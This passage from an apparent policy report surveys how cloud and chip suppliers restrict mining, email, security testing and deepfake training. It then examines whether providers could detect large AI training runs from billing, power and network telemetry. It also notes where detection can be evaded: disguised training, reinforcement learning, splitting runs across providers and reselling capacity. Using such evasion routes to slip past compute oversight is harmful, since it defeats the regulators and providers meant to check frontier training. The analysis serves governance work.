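A thief who is already breaking the law will hardly worry about breaking a contract. The provider can limit the thief's earnings only by detecting the mining and stopping it quickly. A thief with a thousand of the AWS machines in the earlier Monero example would make about $55,000 in a week, and the victim's bill would reach $1.65 million. If the provider stopped the machines after an hour, the thief would make $330 and the bill would be under $10,000.

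Fast enforcement can greatly reduce the damage from each break-in. It may have less effect on the number of break-ins, because automated tools let a thief who loses one account try thousands of others with almost no effort. The thief can also use fewer machines to attract less attention.

A provider could shut down a hijacked account without a mining clause, since using someone else's account already breaks its rules. But when the provider first sees signs of mining, it may not know whether the owner or an intruder is responsible. A ban lets it stop the machines without knowing, and assign blame during the appeal. This is probably the main way the ban helps against theft, though it is also why innocent customers have their machines stopped before they can explain.

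### Whether anyone gets permission

Google's rules still allow mining with approval, but there is little evidence of how approval works. No customer seems to have publicly announced getting permission, and Google doesn't publish how many requests it receives or grants.

The most specific description comes from the reply davedw received on Google's community forum. According to the reply, Google requires verification before a customer can mine, and anyone who wants to continue mining should apply for an invoiced billing account, where customers pay a bill later instead of having a card charged. Nash also wrote in 2019 that Google gave customers who paid by invoice stronger assurances against suspension.

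Google may once have been fairly relaxed about mining by customers it trusted. In March 2020, a support employee told Adarsh S that Google would notify established or verified customers to check that the activity was intended, but would not suspend them. That matches Google's main terms at the time, which were looser than the ones it had adopted by the end of that August.

AWS probably approved some miners before it removed the option, since it described how it monitored them after approval. AWS also looked at applicants' technical plans, whereas Google's forum reply mentions only verification and billing. A customer could pass both of Google's checks by proving its identity and its ability to pay, without Google having to judge whether the mining was a good idea.

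## Other kinds of computing that suppliers have banned or restricted

Suppliers also restrict other lawful kinds of computing. The large cloud companies stop many customers from sending email directly. Customers used to need AWS's approval to test their own defences. Google forbids making deepfakes on its Colab service, and Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they mined Ethereum. The companies enforced these rules in different ways and have since relaxed or dropped several.

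### Outgoing email

Mail servers exchange messages through port 25, so a spammer who rents a cloud machine can use that port to send mail directly to other companies' servers. *Understand outbound SMTP problems in Azure VMs* (Savill, 2017) explained that spammers set up machines on Azure, and outside organisations then put those machines' internet addresses on block lists. Microsoft didn't block port 25 at the time, and its security team removed spammers after detecting them. But an address can stay on a block list after the spammer has gone, and the next customer who receives it may have their mail rejected.

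All three hyperscalers now block outgoing connections to port 25 by default for at least some customers. The provider's network drops anything addressed to that port on an outside machine, so the provider doesn't have to read messages or work out what the customer is running. The block prevents spammers subject to it from using port 25 at all, whereas miners can keep mining until the provider notices.

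The three companies lift the block in different ways. AWS's *How do I remove the restriction on port 25* tells customers to fill in a form explaining why they want to send mail and how they will prevent spam. They must submit a separate request for each region where they have machines, and each may take up to 48 hours to process. AWS still limits how many messages approved customers can send. A customer who is turned down can reapply with a fuller explanation.

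Many customers complained of refusals in the comments below these instructions. AWS had sent several of them the same reply, which said the account had at least one of three problems: past violations, trouble with billing, or no valid reason to send mail. One of these accounts was a few weeks old, and its owner had told AWS about running mail servers since 1995. Another customer asked which problem applied and got a second standard reply. AWS also referred people to its own paid mail service, and some suspected it was refusing requests to sell that service. Like the forum complaints about mining flags, these comments don't show how common such refusals are.

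Google's block used to be broader. Goyal (2015) asked in *Sending Emails with GCE* why a website couldn't send welcome messages, and a Google support employee replied that Google generally blocked outgoing connections on ports 25, 465 and 587. Google has since opened the last two, which usually carry encrypted mail. In June 2020, Google Cloud's *VPC firewall rules overview* still listed port 25 under "Always blocked traffic". Google Cloud now removes the port 25 block automatically once it judges that a project is unlikely to send large volumes of unencrypted mail, but it doesn't explain how it measures that risk.

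Microsoft decides whether to leave port 25 open mainly by the type of contract. The port is open for companies with a standard enterprise agreement. It starts closed on enterprise accounts for developing and testing software, but the customer can run an automatic check that opens it if the account qualifies. It is closed for every other type of account. Microsoft presumably treats the contract as a sign that it knows the customer, much as someone replying on Google's forum told would-be miners to apply for invoiced billing.

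Customers without access to port 25 can still send mail through a relay, a service that delivers messages for customers who log in. Google Cloud recommends relays such as SendGrid and Mailgun, while AWS and Microsoft run their own. A relay company can count each customer's messages and cut off a spammer. An honest customer refused by mistake therefore loses some money and some control over its mail, but can usually stay in business. A developer refused thousands of AI chips would have no similarly cheap substitute.

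### Security testing on AWS

In a penetration test, a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. To a cloud provider, the test can look like a real attack, and a careless test may slow down other customers' systems. AWS used to make customers get approval before they scanned anything, according to *AWS Increases Security Scan Freedom* by Auth0, a company that sells login software.

By March 2019, AWS had dropped this requirement for eight groups of services, including its virtual machines and main database products. It published conditions that applied to everyone instead:

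- Customers could test only their own resources on the listed services, and not the infrastructure that AWS itself runs.
- They could not carry out or simulate a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a system until it stops responding. A testing tool with that ability had to let the user turn it off.
- AWS asked them to keep scans below 1 gigabit or 10,000 requests per second, and recommended leaving out four of its smallest types of machine.
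- If someone reported the test as abuse, the customer had 24 hours to explain the cause and what they had done to prevent it from happening again.
- Customers had to pay for any damage their tests caused to AWS or its other customers.

These conditions concern how a test affects other people. For example, AWS let testers crash a program on their own machine, but not flood the machine with traffic that would also load the shared network. Customers could check a plan against most of the conditions without asking anyone, and if a test went wrong, AWS could learn whom to contact from the abuse reports.

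AWS still required approval for exercises that were harder to describe, such as war games and simulated disasters. The customer had to email the dates, the accounts and systems involved, a telephone number and a detailed plan. AWS promised a personal acknowledgement within two business days and said its manual review could take up to seven days, or longer if it needed more information. Once AWS agreed, the customer could test until the end of the approved period without contacting AWS again.

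AWS treated simulated denial-of-service attacks differently, because they are dangerous on a shared network but some customers need to know whether their systems would survive a real attack. In 2019 it sent most customers who wanted such a test to a few pre-approved vendors. AWS now authorises partner companies to run these simulations within its technical limits without approval for each one, but they must request an exception to exceed those limits.

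AWS's 2026 version of *Penetration Testing* still permits testing on certain services under a published policy. AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, quotes AWS's advice that customers need no approval for tests on their own accounts. But AWS may disallow a test even if nothing in the policy forbids it. It doesn't let customers run security tests on its Connect Customer service, citing the inherent risk of damage and the service's absence from the list of permitted services.

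AWS gave no reason for relaxing the rule. Reviewing every request by hand must have been expensive, and AWS benefits when customers find weaknesses in their own systems before intruders use them to hijack accounts. It has no comparable reason to relax its restrictions on mining.

### Deepfakes and chess training on Google Colab

In 2022, Google added "creating deepfakes" to the activities it forbids on Google Colab, a service for writing and running programs on Google's machines through a web browser. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people, made with AI. Colab is partly free and offers GPUs and Google's own AI chips, so students and hobbyists often use it to train small AI models.

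Until then, people could use Colab to train the models behind DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap, according to The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab*. These programs put one person's face on another's body. The user supplies many pictures of both people, and the program trains a model on them until it can redraw one face with the other's expressions. Training takes most of the computing, so in practice Google's rule against deepfakes prohibits a kind of AI training.

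Google's own list of forbidden activities covers more than the free version of Colab, which is where The Decoder said this change applied. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Colab, in a version from about 2023, divides the activities into two groups. The first is forbidden to everyone who uses the machines that Google manages for Colab, and the second only to people without a positive balance of compute units, the credits that Colab users buy.

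| Activity on Colab's managed machines | Users without paid credits | Users with paid credits |
|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Creating deepfakes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cracking passwords or running denial-of-service attacks | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sharing files, hosting unrelated web services or connecting to remote proxies | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Using several accounts to get round limits | Forbidden | Forbidden |
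| Chess training | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Running distributed computing workers, which do a share of a larger project | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Remote control, or working mainly through a separate web interface | Forbidden | Allowed |

Chess training is also AI training, or at least part of it, and Google's objection to it is plainly about the cost. Google says it restricts the free service to give access to students and under-resourced groups, and prefers users who are actively programming. It gives the same reason for stopping free users who run image generators and similar programs through a web interface. It calls these programs "popular and impressive" but says they need a lot of computing. Anyone who pays can run them. Google admits it doesn't stop every free user who breaks these restrictions, because it tries to support as much as it reasonably can.

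Google bans deepfakes even for paying users, which suggests that it had some reason besides the cost of free computing. It may have worried about pornography made without the subject's consent, or about its own reputation. In its FAQ, Google says only that the activities on the stricter list harm others or help people evade its policies. TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes* considered ethics an obvious explanation, but suggested that deepfake hobbyists might have been taking too many resources from other researchers. The Decoder reported that a DeepFaceLab developer also doubted that Google's motive was ethical.

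For paying users, concern about what deepfakes do to people seems a better explanation than capacity, because Google was willing to sell those users the same machines for chess training. But mining is on the same list and raises no such concern, and capacity could still be the reason, since paid plans also have limits that vary with demand. If concern about deepfakes was the reason, Google has refused a kind of AI training because of what the resulting model might be used for, without a court or regulator ordering it to.

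The rule makes no exception for a film student who has the actors' consent. As with mining, Google forbids the whole activity, so it doesn't have to judge each person's purpose.

Google seems to have enforced the ban by looking for particular code. Users learned about the ban when they tried to run DeepFaceLab and got a warning that they "may be executing code that is disallowed" and might lose some of their access to Colab. Other deepfake code didn't trigger the warning. The Paypers' *Google banks AI systems used to generate deepfakes on Colab* concluded that Google was using a list of known programs and would have to depend on users to report new ones. Google declines to say more about its detection, because people who want to exploit the free computing would use the details.

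A list of known programs can discourage hobbyists who follow a popular tutorial. It is much less useful against someone who can modify a program or write a new one, and large AI developers write their own training software.

The ban covers only Colab's managed machines. Google tells users that Colab's limits don't apply if they connect Colab to their own computer or buy guaranteed computing through Google Cloud or Colab Enterprise. Google Cloud has its own contract terms, including its rule on mining, but someone with a suitable graphics card could still use Colab's interface to train a deepfake model at home.

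Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* still listed both groups of Colab restrictions in October 2026. Google probably lost very little business by adding deepfakes to the stricter group, because most people who trained deepfake models on Colab used free or cheap machines. The ban therefore doesn't show that Google would turn away a developer who spends billions of dollars.

### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

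Nvidia, which designs most of the GPUs used for AI, built a restriction on mining into one of its graphics cards. In early 2021, miners were buying cards that Nvidia had designed for video games, because Ethereum still used proof of work and GPUs were good at it. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February that the RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, because Nvidia wanted more of the cards to reach gamers.

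The detector was in the driver, the software through which a computer controls the card. It checked for specific features of Ethereum's mining calculation and left games and other work running at full speed. Nvidia didn't need to know who owned the card, and the owner couldn't apply for an exemption. Miners could instead buy Nvidia's new mining processors, which had no outputs for a screen, used less power for the same mining and could be packed closer together.

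The limiter could achieve its aim without stopping anyone from mining, as long as miners became unwilling to outbid gamers. Suppose that a card costs $700, mines $8 of coins a day and uses $1 of electricity. It pays for itself in 100 days:

700 ÷ (8 − 1) = 100

If its speed is halved and its electricity use stays the same, it takes 233 days:

700 ÷ (4 − 1) ≈ 233

A gamer would value the card exactly as much as before.

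Nvidia extended the limit in May 2021 to newly made versions of three more powerful cards, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling said the boxes would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label so that buyers would know which version they were getting. Cards already sold kept their full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* reported that Nvidia also changed the firmware, the permanent software on the card, so that the new versions wouldn't work with older drivers that lacked the limit. HEXUS reported that users had by then found the original limiter easy to defeat.

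Nvidia abandoned the limiter after Ethereum moved to proof of stake in September 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* reported that new drivers for Windows and Linux no longer activated it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* tested the change on an RTX 3080 Ti with Ethereum Classic, an offshoot that kept nearly the same mining calculation. The new driver raised the card's speed from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes a second, so the old one had been cutting its speed by about 27%, less than the 50% cut Nvidia had announced for its first limited card. By then, mining was far from profitable even at full speed.

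A limit in the hardware or its driver can restrict people who have never signed a cloud contract, including companies that own their data centres. But Nvidia had to decide what to restrict before it sold the cards, and it limited only one calculation. A cloud company can rewrite a contract clause when the work changes and apply it to machines that have been running for years.

### Which approval rules lasted

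| Restricted work | How the supplier enforces or enforced the rule | Way to get permission | What became of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port 25 at AWS | Network block | Written request, followed by a quota | Still in place |
| Port 25 at Google Cloud | Network block | Automatic, if Google considers the project low-risk | Google has narrowed it since 2015 |
| Port 25 at Azure | Network block | Suitable enterprise contract, or an automatic check for enterprise test accounts | Microsoft added it after April 2017 |
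| Security testing at AWS | Published conditions and abuse reports | None needed for listed services; written request for unusual exercises | AWS had ended general approval by March 2019 |
| Deepfakes on Colab | Warnings about known code | None on managed machines | Google added it in 2022 |
| Ethereum mining on Nvidia's gaming cards | Driver, later with firmware | None; miners could buy a different product | Nvidia dropped it after Ethereum changed |

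AWS relaxed its approval rule for security testing once it could describe harmless tests in terms that customers could check. It still requires individual approval for direct email, probably because nobody can write an equivalent description of harmless mail. A wanted email and an unwanted advertisement can use the same port and software and be almost the same size. They differ in whether the recipient agreed to receive them, which AWS can't see from the connection.

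Google reduced the paperwork another way, by assessing each customer's risk automatically. This is quicker than filling in a form, but it gives a customer who is judged too risky even less basis for an appeal. AWS's quotas are a useful addition to either method because they limit how much spam a wrongly approved customer can send.

Before a provider relaxes a rule, it needs a precise description of acceptable work and a reason to want that work. AWS checked approved miners against an agreed design, but later removed the approval route altogether. Cloud companies do want AI training, so they would have good reason to replace individual approvals with a list of jobs that need none. Small training runs would be easy to list, but it would be much harder to describe in advance which large ones are safe.

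## Whether a provider could recognise a large AI training run

A provider can hardly overlook a customer who rents thousands of AI chips for months, because it has to reserve, power and bill for the chips, but it may not know what the customer is using them for. A company running a popular chatbot can rent as many of the same chips as one training a new model, so a provider that doesn't read its customers' code has to tell the two apart from measurements.

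### What a provider can see

Providers record a lot about how customers use their machines, mostly for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues reviewed the records that could help identify a large training run, and the table lists the main ones.

| Information | What it suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and the network between them | Whether the customer could train a large model at all | The customer may use the chips for something else |
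| Hours billed | The most computing the customer can have done | Idle hours count too |
| Activity of the chips and their memory | Training usually keeps chips steadily busy, while inference varies | Hard to collect when the customer controls all the software on the machine |
| Power use | How hard the machines are working, and perhaps at what | Power doesn't rise in proportion to computing |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines share a job, and how they divide it | Network equipment can't measure traffic inside a machine |
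| Code, training data and settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | Providers ordinarily don't look at these |

Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify the billing information in the first two rows. They claim that a provider could estimate how much computing a customer has used, which they call compute accounting, and classify the customer's workloads, both without looking at code or data. They rate compute accounting as feasible and workload classification as "likely feasible" for large training and inference jobs.

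They think a provider couldn't currently tell which data a developer had used, or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities, without access to the developer's code or data. So these records might show that somebody is training a very large model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

### From a bill to a number of operations

A developer can estimate the computing for a training run from the size of the model and the amount of data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The usual approximation is:

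training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 in the formula comes from two steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computing (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) and so adds another four operations. A model with 1 trillion parameters that learns from 16.7 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 FLOP. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large ones do, the formula counts only those.

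A provider doesn't know how many parameters or tokens the customer is using, but it can reach the same total from the hardware:

compute used = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation here is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer's software achieves. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which Biden's former executive order required developers to report, would take:

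10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

69.4 million ÷ 20,000 chips ≈ 3,470 hours, or 145 days

Large customers negotiate their prices privately, so the cost is uncertain. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $139 million, or $960,000 a day. Each extra dollar on the hourly price would add $69 million.

Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of this size would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the formula above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough for the run. Few customers rent even 38,000, so the correction makes no practical difference to the argument.

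The run would also use a lot of electricity. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which an H100 server drew up to 8.4 kilowatts while training, 18% below the manufacturer's rating. At eight chips per server, the 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 servers, which together would draw up to 21 megawatts, not counting cooling.

A provider can estimate how much computation a customer has used, either roughly from the customer's bills or more precisely from measurements. Bills alone give an upper limit if the provider assumes 100% utilisation. For example, 69.4 million chip-hours of H100 time can't have produced more than 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The provider can then ignore every customer whose upper limit is below the size a rule covers, which would be nearly all of them.

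For customers above that limit, the provider could read the chips' counters or measure how much data passes through their memory. It would need to choose its utilisation figure carefully, because Nvidia's standard reading shows how much of the time a chip is active, not how close it comes to its peak speed. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives a figure approaching 80% for training, presumably because it measures something other than the 40% in the example. Using 80% instead of 40% in the formula would double the provider's estimate.

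The peak speed also depends on how the software stores numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed in the example. Some chip counters record which format a job uses, but Heim and colleagues say that providers seldom collect such detailed data on individual customers and would have to explain the practice in their terms of service. A twofold error would not matter for a customer at a tenth of the limit, but it could put a customer near the limit on the wrong side of it.

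Both methods give the customer's total compute, but a rule about large training runs would apply to individual runs. A customer with 20,000 chips could train one model with 10^26 FLOP or ten models with 10^25 each.

Network traffic can help a provider work out which chips are running the same training job. *LLMPrism* (2025) presents a tool for finding faults on training platforms, where the provider's engineers know which machines each customer rents but not what jobs are running on them. Chips that share a training job exchange data with each other and not with chips on other jobs. The tool therefore groups chips that communicate, directly or through other chips, and treats each group as one job. It needs only about a minute of traffic records. The tool assumes that the machines are training models, so the provider would have to establish that another way.

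### Telling training from inference

In a typical large training run, each chip processes its share of a batch of data. The chips then exchange results and update the model before starting the next batch. They repeat this cycle, often about once a second, for weeks or months. The load from inference depends more on when users send requests, so it varies less predictably.

The difference between training and inference matters to engineers planning a data centre's power supply, because they can install more servers than it could support at full power if the servers seldom peak together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* summarises a study of cloud data centres that found about 21% spare capacity of this kind with inference but only about 3% with training, because the chips in a training run peak together.

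Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to be recognisable by its tens of thousands of chips in fairly constant use, characteristic traffic between machines, and little contact with the internet. As evidence that software could recognise such patterns, they cited earlier work in which a classifier told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT. They warned that researchers in this field had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use.

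Three studies from 2026 provide more direct evidence, though they have similar limits. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings that Nvidia's chips report as standard, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They took these once a second during 1,404 runs of AI training, inference and other work on nine chip models. The other work included scientific calculations, video rendering and 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining.

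Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the samples of other work as training. These results include training jobs that the researchers had disguised. An earlier version, trained and tested only on undisguised jobs, averaged 97.6% accuracy on kinds of work missing from its training data. That figure is probably the better guide to how a classifier would perform on a customer's unfamiliar software.

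The largest of these jobs used eight chips, and a run on 20,000 chips would be 2,500 times as large. Rahman and Tajdari found jobs on several chips easier to recognise than jobs on one, because the chips exchange data in distinctive ways. Very large runs might be even easier to recognise, but they didn't test any.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the electric current in the cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip 10 million times a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models not included in its training data.

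Gargiulo and Kulp attribute much of this success to a brief dip in recorded power use when training updates the model's parameters. During an update, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, which uses less power. Inference doesn't update the parameters, so it has no such dip. The researchers made the task easier by ensuring that every training recording contained at least one complete update.

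The method is designed for an inspector who doesn't trust the data centre's operator. A cloud company can read the chips' own sensors, so it would have little reason to clamp probes to thousands of chips unless it suspected a customer of tampering with the readings.

A power meter on the whole building might also be enough to detect training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre in which one large job used 90% of the power that went to AI work. When that job is training, total power rises during each round of calculation and falls while the chips exchange results. The paper's software looks for this rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

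The software recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, and gave false alarms in 1% of the samples where inference replaced the large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the software caught only a third of the runs because the readings were too far apart to show the rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used one reading a second, so it presumably relied more on other signs, such as how much power and memory were in use.

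A false alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre with no large training run, because each day contains 288 five-minute samples. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's samples into a single judgement, which gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. A provider could do the same with any of these measurements, since a large run lasts for months and the provider can wait longer than five minutes to decide.

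The rhythm doesn't prove that a customer is training a model, because batch inference, in which a customer runs a model on a large stock of waiting documents, can have a similar cycle. The method also can't measure the size of a training run. This is less of a problem for a cloud provider than for an outside inspector, because the provider's billing records show how many chips the customer is using.

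Kimpson and colleagues ran their simulation without data supplied by a real data centre. They based the training part on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real power records. The accuracy of their false alarm rate depends on how realistic the inference part is.

All three teams also tested ways of disguising training. Most of these failed or made the training less efficient, but a few escaped detection some of the time.

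### Reinforcement learning

None of these studies shows that a provider can tell pre-training from reinforcement learning. Pre-training is the first and often the largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only forms of fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with more data. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their runs, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated only pre-training and fine-tuning.

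The omission matters because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the ROME agent, involves a lot of inference. The model writes many attempts at each task, and a program or another model scores them before the training software updates the model. A provider might see periods of inference followed by short updates. If the developer used separate machines for inference and updates, the provider might see one group of machines that appeared to run only inference.

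Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, while learning from it takes about 6. If the developer trains once on every token that the model writes, the writing accounts for a quarter of the computing:

2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25%

If the developer discards nine tokens in ten and trains only on the rest, the writing accounts for more than three-quarters:

2 ÷ (2 + 0.6) ≈ 77%

Chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text, so this work would take up an even larger share of the chip-hours. A classifier that labelled most of those hours as inference would be correct but would miss that they were part of a training run.

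Compute accounting works better for reinforcement learning, because chips × time × peak speed × utilisation covers the compute the model spends generating text as well as the compute spent training on it. The provider would have to use a lower utilisation figure and know whether the rule counts text generation. The formula based on parameters and training tokens leaves text generation out.

Reinforcement learning also weakens one of the signs that Heim and colleagues expected, which is that a training run has little contact with the internet. A model that is learning to use websites or other online services needs outside connections.

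*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises a broader doubt about whether training and inference will remain distinct. Developers can improve a model's answers by using more computing each time somebody uses it, and they can adapt finished models more effectively than before. If training and inference start to use hardware more similarly, measurements will distinguish them less reliably. A rule that applied only to training would also cover less of what makes a model capable.

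### Training and mining as targets

Training is harder than mining to recognise from its behaviour, but large training runs are much easier to find.

| Feature | Cryptocurrency mining | Large AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One machine is enough | Thousands of chips for weeks or months |
| Outside connection | Usually regular contact with a mining pool | None needed |
| Calculation | One of a few published hash functions | The developer's own software, which changes often |
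| Processor use | Steadily high | Usually steadily high |
| Permitted work that looks similar | Rendering, scientific computing, AI | Large inference jobs, some scientific computing |
| Customers to check | Anyone with an account | The few who rent enough chips |
| Confirmation | The suspected pool's reply | The customer's explanation, compared with measurements |
| Time to investigate | Minutes, before the bill grows | Days or weeks, before the run finishes |

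Miners can't change their currency's hash function, so a provider can look for the same features for years. AI developers keep changing their models, training methods and chips, and each change can alter the patterns of power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues therefore expect providers would have to keep updating their classifiers. A classifier trained on the large runs of 2024 might not recognise those of 2026, and there are few runs of that size to train it on.

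False positives are less of a problem when looking for large training runs, because few customers rent enough chips for one. Suppose 100,000 customers rent AI chips from a provider and 90,000 of them do no training. A classifier with a 3% false positive rate would wrongly flag 2,700 of them. But if only 20 customers rent at least 10,000 chips each, and 8 of those do no training, the provider can expect fewer than one wrong flag among the large customers. Its staff could also check all 20 by hand.

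Heim and colleagues outline a procedure for recognising large training runs. The provider lists the types of cluster that could train a frontier model efficiently. Any customer who wants one must verify their identity and declare what they intend to do with it. The provider then uses automated measurements to classify the workload, and investigates if the result is uncertain or contradicts the declaration.

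The declaration partly serves the same purpose as a mining pool's reply in CryptoCatch, the mining detector described earlier. It is weaker evidence because a customer may lie, whereas a pool's reply confirms what the pool is. However, a company that spends $139 million under its own name has a lot to lose from lying to its supplier, unlike somebody mining with a stolen card.

The provider could also spend a week talking to the customer before deciding whether to stop the run, which it can't do when it suspects a hijacker. In that week, the 20,000 chips in the example would complete only about 5% of a 10^26 FLOP run.

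A provider would learn less from correctly identifying a training run than from correctly identifying mining. If a provider bans mining outright, evidence of mining is enough to establish a violation. Most large training runs would be lawful and profitable for the provider, so it would still have to find out whether this one needed approval and had it.

### Encrypted memory and divided work

Confidential computing encrypts memory, which blocks Google's scan for mining software, but it would do less to hide a large training run. The provider could still count the chips, bill for the hours, and measure the power use and the traffic between machines. The encryption would mainly hide code and data, which the provider normally doesn't inspect.

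A provider may see less when a customer rents bare-metal machines and runs all the software itself. The provider then has no hypervisor on the machine, and Heim and colleagues say that readings from the chips become difficult to collect. The provider still controls the network and the electricity supply.

The same encryption hardware might eventually help a provider check a customer's claims. It can produce a signed statement about the software that ran inside the protected area without revealing what else was there. A developer could use this to prove that it had done a particular safety test or kept a run below a certain size. Heim and colleagues note that nobody has fully tested these methods in commercial use, and proofs about training are less developed than proofs about finished models.

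Splitting a run among providers limits what each one knows, and better sensors can't fix that. If a developer divided the 10^26 FLOP run equally among ten companies, each would supply about 2,000 chips for 145 days. Each would know it had a substantial customer but would have records of only 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and colleagues argue that it would be hard for a developer to avoid a limit on the size of training runs by splitting a run among several providers. They expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the limit were slightly above today's largest runs, a developer of the next generation would have to use more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few companies have enough suitable chips, and splitting the work that widely would slow it down. The argument is weaker for a run only slightly above the limit, which would need far fewer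 providers.

They also recommend recording how fast a customer is computing, as well as the total amount of computation. A customer who uses a very large cluster for a short time may stay below the limit at that provider, but the speed shows that the customer could be doing part of a much larger training run.

A company with several data centres can add up a customer's use across all of them. To do the same, separate companies would have to share commercially sensitive information about their customers, which could breach competition law. They would also have to know which accounts under different names belong to the same developer, and they can't tell that from chip readings.

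## What an approval rule for large training runs would have to settle

A cloud company that requires prior approval for mining can refuse every request without giving a reason and lose little business. It wants customers to do large training runs, so a rule about them would have to let most go ahead and give someone grounds for stopping the rest. The rule would need a definition of training, a compute threshold, an approver, a test, a deadline, and some way to cover developers that own their data centres. American and European lawmakers have worked on several of these points since 2023, but the main AI laws they have passed don't require developers to get permission before training a large model.

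### The mining clause rewritten for AI

A provider could adapt the mining clause in one sentence:

> Customers may not use our services, or let their end users use them, to train an AI model with more than 10^26 FLOP without our prior written approval.

Unlike the mining clauses, this rule has a numerical threshold, so almost every customer could tell at once that it doesn't apply to them. The rule is much less clear for the few customers it would affect.

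Fine-tuning causes the first difficulty. Suppose a customer downloads a model whose developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train it, and uses another 10^21 to adapt it. The adaptation takes eight H100 chips less than four days and costs about $1,400 at $2 per chip-hour. If the clause counts all the computing used to train the model, this customer needs approval. If it counts only the customer's own computing, another customer could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP to the same model without approval.

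Legislators have dealt with this in different ways, but none of the following three rules would cover the customer with the $1,400 bill. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, gave fine-tuning its own threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, counts fine-tuning toward a total of 10^26 FLOP, but it covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves.

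The draft clause also doesn't specify whether generating text during reinforcement learning counts as training. In the earlier example of a developer that discards nine tokens in ten, learning from the rest accounts for about 23% of the computation. If "train" covered only that learning, a job that used 10^26 FLOP in total would count as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold.

A run can also grow beyond its planned size. A developer might plan to use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, see good results and carry on. With the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, the run would pass the threshold after 145 days. A miner breaks a mining ban with the first hash, but this developer would break no rule until then, when it would be too late for prior approval. The developer could also save the model just below the threshold and call the continuation a new run.

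SB 53 avoids part of this problem by covering a developer that intends to use enough computing. A provider can't see a customer's intentions, so it would have to rely on what the customer declares or count the computing that a reservation makes possible. At full speed, 20,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. A provider that required approval for any reservation of that size would catch growing runs, but it would also catch a chatbot company that rents the same chips to serve its users. That company would at least have to declare that it wasn't training a model.

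### Customers who resell their machines

The provider deals with the company whose name is on the account. If that company resells its reserved machines, the provider may approve one developer's plan and then host a different developer's training run. A developer could also buy capacity from several resellers and stay below the threshold with each.

AWS already restricts this kind of trade. It rents AI machines for fixed periods as Capacity Blocks. Under its service terms of May 2026, customers couldn't resell the blocks or buy them through a third party. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the terms of 9 July with those of 17 July and found that AWS had extended the resale ban to On-Demand Capacity Reservations, which hold a wider range of machines for a customer. Under the new clause, AWS can cancel the purchase or shut down the machines if it merely suspects that a customer has resold a reservation.

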